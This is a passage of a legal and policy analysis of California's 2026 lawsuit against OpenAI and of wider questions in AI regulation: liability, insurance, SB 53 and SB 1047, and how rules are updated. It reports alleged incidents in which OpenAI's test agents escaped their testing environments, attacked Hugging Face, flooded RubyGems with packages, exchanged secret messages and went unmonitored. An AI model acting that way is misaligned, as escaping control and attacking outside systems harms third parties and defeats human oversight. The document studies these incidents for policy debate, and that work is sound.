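The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments they could not break out of. He calls these statements misleading, alleging that OpenAI removed protections during testing, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary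 of the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that one of those policies, the *Preparedness Framework*, called for.

The state is therefore trying to hold OpenAI to a document that the company treats as voluntary. Laws against deception apply to a company's public statements in any document, so OpenAI gains less than it might seem by keeping its firmest promises out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for SB 53.

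The claim looks strongest where OpenAI described what it was already doing. The company has admitted that its monitors were not running on the July tests, so a statement that led people to believe otherwise would be hard to defend. The argument based on the framework looks weaker. The framework ties most safeguards for a High model to its release or to large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could reply that it never promised to monitor tests.

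The nuisance claim does not require OpenAI to have broken a promise. A public nuisance is something that harms a considerable number of people or interferes with their use of property, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet, and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The strength of that evidence depends on what OpenAI counted, since 80 harmless incidents would support the claim less than a few serious ones.

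Some of the alleged incidents burdened other people. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports an allegation that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, in May and June. Bonta also alleges that RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages.

Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers in 2021 and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. Bonta's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance claim than either of these, because it concerns an activity that OpenAI ran itself,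 not a product it sold to willing customers. Bonta may find it harder to show that the nuisance still exists, since OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI cannot defend itself against a charge of misleading the public by showing that other companies have the same problem, but this might help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

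In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits also ask the same court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their case is harder than Bonta's because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves.

### Why the state could sue without a reportable incident

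In August a state official said that the July attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for requiring OpenAI to notify the Office of Emergency Services. The attack could still be unlawful, and SB 53 leaves the state's other legal remedies in place.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a court can treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state would first have to prove the breach of SB 53, for instance by showing that OpenAI had not followed the framework that SB 53 requires. The deception claim avoids both that difficulty and SB 53's exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

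Bonta's office can also demand documents, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot do. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld details about "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). If so, the subpoena achieved little by itself. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, since the state can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over records.

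### What the state could win

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each of the two OpenAI defendants for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If each of the 17,600 hacking actions in July counted as a violation, the penalty would be $88 million. A court could also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted the misleading communications and charged $1,250 for each.

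The state also wants OpenAI to give up any money it gained through the alleged violations. That sum would be hard to calculate, because much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never sold.

A court order could matter more than the money. Bonta wants one that stops the alleged violations and ends the nuisance. OpenAI adopted its offline training and central shutdown system voluntarily and can drop them. If a judge ordered OpenAI to keep such measures, or OpenAI agreed to do so in a court-approved settlement, it would need the court's permission to stop and could face further penalties for disobeying. But a contested case can take years, and by then an order written for the models of 2026 might no longer fit the ones OpenAI is training.

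### The agreement of 2025

California already had one enforceable agreement with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit business under its control. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general protect charitable assets, so those of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, could have challenged the plan in court. The California Attorney General's office investigated for about a year and a half and obtained concessions, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

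The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to. Its main terms on safety are:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission (ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) and not shareholders' profits.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally stop it.
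- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's powers.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The committee could halt a model's release for a reason that is not in the *Preparedness Framework*, including a danger that nobody foresaw.

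Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI cannot rewrite it on its own, the way Anthropic rewrote its policy. The terms apply only to the two parties, so a worried employee or a watchdog group cannot enforce them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar terms in a separate document, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls a "Statement of No Objection".

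A government normally loses its leverage once it grants an approval. Bonta could threaten to oppose the restructuring, which OpenAI badly wanted, but that threat would have lost most of its force once the deal closed. The state kept some leverage by giving its approval in exchange for continuing duties. The approval also depended on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information. A court would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had put money into it, so an order to comply is the more realistic remedy. The agreement sets no fine for a breach.

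The most important term is also among the hardest to enforce. Directors who approve a risky release can say that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves the mission, and a claim that they were really thinking about profits would be hard to prove. The agreement mostly settles who decides and on what grounds, and it sets no minimum level of safety.

Outsiders have trouble even checking whether OpenAI is keeping to the two agreements. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments under them. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken, including the duty to consider only the mission. The reviewers work for Encode and for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI later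 that month, but they presumed compliance on so many items, which suggests that they were not simply looking for breaches.

They also found that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director by late October and had not yet named one. However, Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and that nobody had objected.

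It is unclear what the committee knew before the July attack. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's disclosure that on 27 June its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The attorney general's office could ask at the quarterly meetings whether anyone told the committee. However, Bonta chose to base the November lawsuit on general statutes that apply to any company.

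### Liability for harm

A duty to pay for harm could cover an accident that no legislator foresaw. Under negligence law, a person or company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care has to pay for it, and a court decides afterwards what reasonable care would have been. For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts impose strict liability, which means paying for the harm even if one was careful.

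Plaintiffs are already trying these theories against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states filed suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

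LASST's suit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering someone's systems without permission. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This rules out the obvious defence that the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even with the statute, LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

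Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, the most it can expect to pay is

p × min(H, A).

Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion, but the company can expect to lose at most $500 million. If it cares only about its own money, it will spend at most $500 million on preventing the pandemic, even though spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society.

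The difficulty of proving causation lowers the company's expected loss further. If a terrorist used an AI model along with textbooks and a trained accomplice, the victims might be unable to prove that the model made the difference. A 50% chance of proving it would halve the expected loss to $250 million. Compensation also cannot undo some kinds of damage, such as deaths, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to award it.

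Near misses create the opposite problem. The known financial damage from the July attack was small, so compensating the victims would cost OpenAI little, however alarming the attack was. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the part of the risk for which nobody could ever collect compensation.

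In the pandemic example, the uncollectable part is $9.5 trillion, which at a 0.1% risk has an expected value of $9.5 billion. If smaller accidents that reveal the same danger have a 10% chance of happening, the extra damages for each would have to be

$9.5 billion ÷ 0.10 = $95 billion.

The company could pay that. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. An award on this scale would therefore probably need a new statute, and even then it might face a constitutional challenge. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which AI companies and their testers themselves struggle to do.

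### Insurance

If companies had to insure themselves against the harm they might do, they would pay for some of the risk before an accident. An insurer that expects to pay for disasters has a reason to charge careless customers more and refuse the worst ones, and it may also check their safeguards. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors into the factories they covered because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one.

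Nuclear power has the best-known compulsory scheme. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy insurance, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. The fund gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others, which would be useful among AI companies that blame their rivals for the pace of development. But the law caps the operators' liability at that total, so the public bears the risk of any damage beyond it.

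Insurers find AI difficult to price. They have few past claims to learn from, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some prefer not to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI at the start of 2026. A legislature could make cover compulsory, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it, and a low limit would leave the largest risks with whoever bears them now.

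### Terms set by buyers

A customer can demand that the seller put a safety promise in the purchase contract. The customer can enforce that promise, unlike a pledge on a website, by refusing to keep paying or by suing.

The US government has used its contracts this way, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to put two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the supplier must pay to remove the model. The order required no new legislation. A government could use the same kind of clause to require incident reports, or proof that a supplier had recently tested its shutdown system.

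Such clauses usually cover the product the customer buys, so they might not have applied to OpenAI's research model. A buyer may also want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and moved to cut ties with the company when it refused.

### Do lawsuits teach companies to promise less?

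The objection that SB 53 encourages companies to promise less also applies to these lawsuits, and the differences between OpenAI's two frameworks give it some support. The *Frontier Governance Framework* omits the duty to halt development and, as Not For Private Gain points out, is weaker on outside testing. It says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", while the older *Preparedness Framework* provides for work with third parties. The newer framework also applies mainly to released models, whereas the older one covers internal models too.

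This is only suggestive, because OpenAI kept the stronger framework on its website. The November lawsuit makes keeping it there riskier. If Bonta wins on the monitoring claim, OpenAI will have a reason to weaken the *Preparedness Framework* as well.

American privacy law has faced the same problem for longer. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission brought its first internet privacy case, against the web host GeoCities, for misleading users about what it did with their personal information. Companies that had promised nothing were much harder to pursue, and many companies wrote long policies full of exceptions. California responded with a law, in force since 2004, that requires commercial websites to publish a privacy policy on set topics and to follow it. SB 53 has much the same design, and under both laws a company must address the required topics but can still do so in vague terms.

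The Commission also began to treat poor data security as an unfair practice, whatever the company had promised. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. Liability of this kind can remove a company's incentive to delete its promises. Suppose an AI company would gain $5 million in customers' trust by promising to monitor its tests, and that there is a 10% chance it will fail to monitor them and have to pay $100 million. If it pays only for breaking a promise, the promise has an expected cost of $10 million, and the company does better to delete it. If it would owe the $100 million for unmonitored tests anyway, deleting the promise saves nothing and loses the $5 million.

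Bonta's nuisance claim and LASST's computer crime claim are of this second kind, since neither depends on what OpenAI promised. The weakness of such claims is that companies may not learn what the law requires until a court rules. In the meantime, a detailed framework can help mainly those companies that expect to keep their promises. Following a good framework is evidence that a company took reasonable care, and breaking one is evidence that it did not.

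## How rules are updated, postponed and repealed

Bonta could apply old statutes to AI agents because the statutes are broadly worded. A detailed law such as SB 53 does not cover what its drafters failed to foresee until someone amends it. But the amendment process can also create gaps. Rules go out of date if nobody can change them, but making them easy to change also makes them easy to weaken, as Anthropic's revisions of its own policy showed.

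### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can still change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. Once the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to detect and cheap to correct.

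The "pacing problem" is that law adapts more slowly than technology changes. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues, uses the term and gives two causes. Many laws assume that technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting them. Even lawmakers who know what to fix may therefore act too late. A US law of 1986, for example, lets the police obtain emails without a full search warrant once a provider has stored them for more than 180 days. It was written this way because storage was expensive then and old messages looked abandoned. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to change this, but the Senate never passed the bill.

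California's legislative calendar can delay changes to an AI law. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face. If the training needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, it falls about fivefold in that time. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

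### Plans that changed before they were tested

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He did not need Congress to do this because Biden had issued the order without it.

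The European Union has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the European Commission refused. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and some member states had not chosen their enforcement authorities. In May 2026 negotiators agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

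Colorado's AI Act never took effect in its original form. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about things like jobs and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he had reservations about its effect on the technology industry, and asked legislators to improve it before its start date of 1 February 2026. Technology companies and consumer groups failed to agree on changes, so in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower act, mainly about notices and explanations, which starts in January 2027.

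Europe's reason for changing its rules is the easiest to defend, since a company can hardly follow a standard that nobody has finished. But expecting a postponement can help cause one. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company €1 million more than preparing late, and that missing the deadline costs €3 million. The company can expect to save money by waiting if it thinks the chance of a postponement is above two thirds. If enough companies wait, few are ready when the date approaches, and their unreadiness becomes an argument for the postponement they expected.

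### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can also block state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules inside President Trump's spending package. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Government Technology noted that Congress was still considering the package when California's experts published the report that led to SB 53. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

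Trump then tried without Congress, through an order of 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. California State Senator Josh Becker replied that Trump had "tried this before and it was soundly rejected by both parties" (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order*, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois survived. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill to write the order into law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026).

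The newest proposal is a draft by members of both parties called the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, and the next Congress begins on 3 January. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state rules with federal ones. Whether that would be an update or a repeal depends on how strict the federal rules are.

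### SB 1047 and the case for acting early

The longest argument about timing in AI law concerns SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before using or releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass deaths or comparable harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

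OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the risks behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the same announcement, he reported signing a different bill that expanded the Office of Emergency Services' work on AI threats to infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024). His veto message objected to regulating models by size. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large ones. R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes that phrase with approval.

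SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonable risk. The July 2025 version still required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The September amendments also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

After the Hugging Face attack, Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have applied to it, since the bill could be triggered in several ways. The bill's text only partly supports this view. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases" the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acts on its own in ways no user requested. The July agents did that, and the definition required neither an injury nor deception. But OpenAI's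 lawyers could have disputed whether the attack met the "demonstrably increases" standard, much as they could dispute whether it met SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A report would also have come after the attack. To prevent the attack, SB 1047 would have had to change how OpenAI ran its tests. The bill's duty to assess a model before use did not cover use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", but its rules on safety plans and shutdown did apply during testing. Audits might also have helped, but they were to begin in 2026, so OpenAI might not have completed its first one by July. The earlier version analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would not have required audits until 2028.

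A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, more modestly, that SB 1047 "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years". That seems about right, since California is only now considering mandatory outside checks and shutdown powers again. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, also called the veto a mistake.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal and wants an institute to oversee reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. A federal approach might produce a better rule than any state could write, but Congress has not passed one in the two years since the veto.

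The best argument against acting early is that legislators may lock in bad rules, a point Ziosi and colleagues make in *Trust but Verify*. Two weeks after SB 1047 passed the legislature, for example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Much of a model's ability then came to depend on computing power used after training, which the bill's threshold did not count.

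Yet waiting did not correct that mistake, because SB 53 adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold a year later. Legislators learned more during the delay, but companies also had more time to lobby, and the incident definition that failed in 2026 resulted partly from late concessions. A delay helps only if someone uses it to collect evidence that then affects the text. The mistake could also have been corrected under SB 1047, which would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

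### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and improve security throughout development.

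OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents' secret messages in May, which stayed inside OpenAI, or the escape in September, when an agent sent a question to a public chatbot. A regulator would most want to hear about early warnings like those last two.

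Critics questioned the motive as well. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established companies if the rules eventually reached smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about small companies a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules. SB 53's heavier duties still exempt smaller companies, so among OpenAI's rivals, the extra costs would for now mostly affect the large ones. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

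OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible rules until they amount to a national standard. It has also lobbied directly for a national law, asking Congress in September for compulsory testing, independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

### The bills of December 2026

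OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session, and legislators did not change SB 53's definition of an incident. They did pass two related bills. SB 813, which became law on 9 September according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI models. The other bill creates a register of AI auditors.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to study further changes. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) created no duty for any company, but it gave the agencies until 16 November to advise on placing independent checkers inside AI laboratories, verifying companies' safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) notes that some of these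 ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. They propose that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, wanted Governor Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

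Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would revise SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

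SB 27, by Josh Becker, would go further and require developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit the share used for frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

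Bonta's office, Encode and the advocacy group Secure AI Project sponsor both AB 1 and SB 27. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the bills in a personal capacity. One OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about SB 27's limits on shares of computing power. Such shares are hard to regulate, because a company can raise its safety share by relabelling other research as safety work, and an outside verifier would have to judge the real purpose of each project.

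Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but a year ago he would not have endorsed such a bill because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He has not dismissed that fear, but he now thinks that AI may soon be able to improve itself and that waiting is the greater risk. He is responding to Collingridge's dilemma in the belief that time is running out, which would be a poor reason to pass the bill if his forecast is wrong.

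### Letting an agency revise the definitions

Legislators can avoid some of these delays by letting an agency update parts of a law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, but legislators removed this power in September and required only an annual report on the definitions. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law.

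An agency can act within months and employ specialists. But it can also raise a threshold until it exempts most companies, and its leaders may answer to a governor or president who wants that. Companies need to persuade only a few officials, often on technical points that attract little attention. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence and take public comments makes this harder, but also slows useful changes. SB 27 would make mistakes in either direction more serious, because the same office could set a limit that stops important research or one too loose to have any effect.

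### Scheduled reviews

SB 53 relies on reviews by California's Department of Technology, which must advise the Legislature on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the definitions to be reviewed as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not include "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in July, so the department could complete every review without examining it.

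The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already criticised the arrangement in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that SB 53 "lacks updateability" and that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. Newsom's office is right that the drafters expected the law to change, but a report changes nothing unless legislators act on it, and they can use the next review as a reason to postpone a decision. Reviews also give opponents a regular occasion to ask for a weaker law.

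### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it. This makes it easier to get rid of a bad early rule, because no majority is needed to repeal it, but it also lets opponents end a good rule by blocking its renewal. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. A law can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to. In September 2025, a federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute. Congress temporarily restored it six weeks later.

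Expiry dates suit rules that might do harm if they lasted, such as a cap on research or a federal override of state laws. They suit basic reporting duties less well, because an AI company that expects a reporting law to lapse next year has little reason to build the systems it needs to comply.

### Duties that rise automatically

A law can also contain its own updates. It might require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain test, or lower its compute threshold every year by a fixed formula. These changes take effect without a new vote or a new decision by an official, so a deadlocked legislature or a reluctant agency can't stop them.

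The formula is hard to choose in advance. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and divides it by three each year, but the compute needed for a dangerous ability starts at the same level and only halves each year. After four years, the threshold would be 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, while the dangerous ability would still need 10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴. The threshold would be about five times too low (81 ÷ 16) and would cover many harmless models. If the compute needed fell faster than the threshold, the law would miss dangerous models.

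When a duty depends on a trigger, whoever controls the trigger can also control whether the duty applies. A company that runs its own tests can avoid a result that would trigger a duty, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests. The European Commission's first proposal for delaying the high-risk rules had a similar flaw, because it tied their start to the completion of technical standards, with a final date in case the standards were never completed. Companies' experts help write those standards, so some of the people who would benefit from a delay could have caused one. The May agreement used fixed dates instead.

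### Making it harder to weaken a rule than to strengthen it

Since 1987, American energy law has allowed the Department of Energy to tighten efficiency standards for appliances but not to relax them. In 2004 a federal appeals court used this rule to stop the department from weakening a new standard for air conditioners. The rule binds the department but not Congress, which can repeal it.

Californian voters can bind their legislators more firmly by passing a law as a ballot measure. Proposition 24, passed in 2020, lets the Legislature amend the state's privacy law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. Companies can use ballot measures too. That same year, Uber, Lyft and other companies funded Proposition 22, which kept their drivers as contractors and required a seven-eighths vote for most amendments. An AI company with enough money could lock in a weak safety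 law as easily as campaigners could lock in a strict one.

A one-way rule could apply to companies' frameworks too. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A stricter law could let improvements take effect immediately but make a company wait, or get the state's approval, before weakening anything. Someone would then have to decide which changes count as weakening. When Anthropic revised its threshold for biological weapons in May 2026, it narrowed the kind of help that counted and widened the range of weapons. A regulator would have struggled to classify that revision, and a company could deliberately bundle a large weakening with a small improvement.

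Congress could set a minimum standard that states may exceed but not fall below, which would let them respond to incidents Congress had not foreseen. A coalition that included ARI, Encode and Consumer Reports asked the Senate for this on 16 September 2026, in a letter published by ARI (2026). Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the main complaint behind attempts to override state laws. The Great American AI Act would settle that complaint in the companies' favour for three years, and as drafted it could block parts of AB 1 and SB 27 before either had been applied to an incident.

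## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

When a company binds itself, or a state binds the companies within its reach, everyone else remains free to carry on. Anthropic gave this as a reason for no longer promising to pause alone. A joint commitment is meant to solve this problem by making each party's restraint conditional on the others'. Whether it needs penalties depends on how much a party could gain by breaking it.

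### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pause work on a dangerous kind of model or race ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival pauses, the company does better by pausing too (4 instead of 3). If the rival races, it does better by racing (2 instead of 0). Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable, because neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each company wants to pause if it is confident enough that the other will. If *q* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4q and racing is worth

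3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q.

Pausing is the better choice when q is above two thirds.

That is harder to reach with more companies. Suppose there are six, and the payoff from pausing falls to 0 if even one races. If each of a company's five rivals is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The company would race, even though it prefers a joint pause and thinks each rival will probably pause.

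A promise to pause provides little assurance by itself, because even a company that secretly plans to race has a reason to make one. Its payoff is 3 if its rival pauses and only 2 if the rival doesn't.

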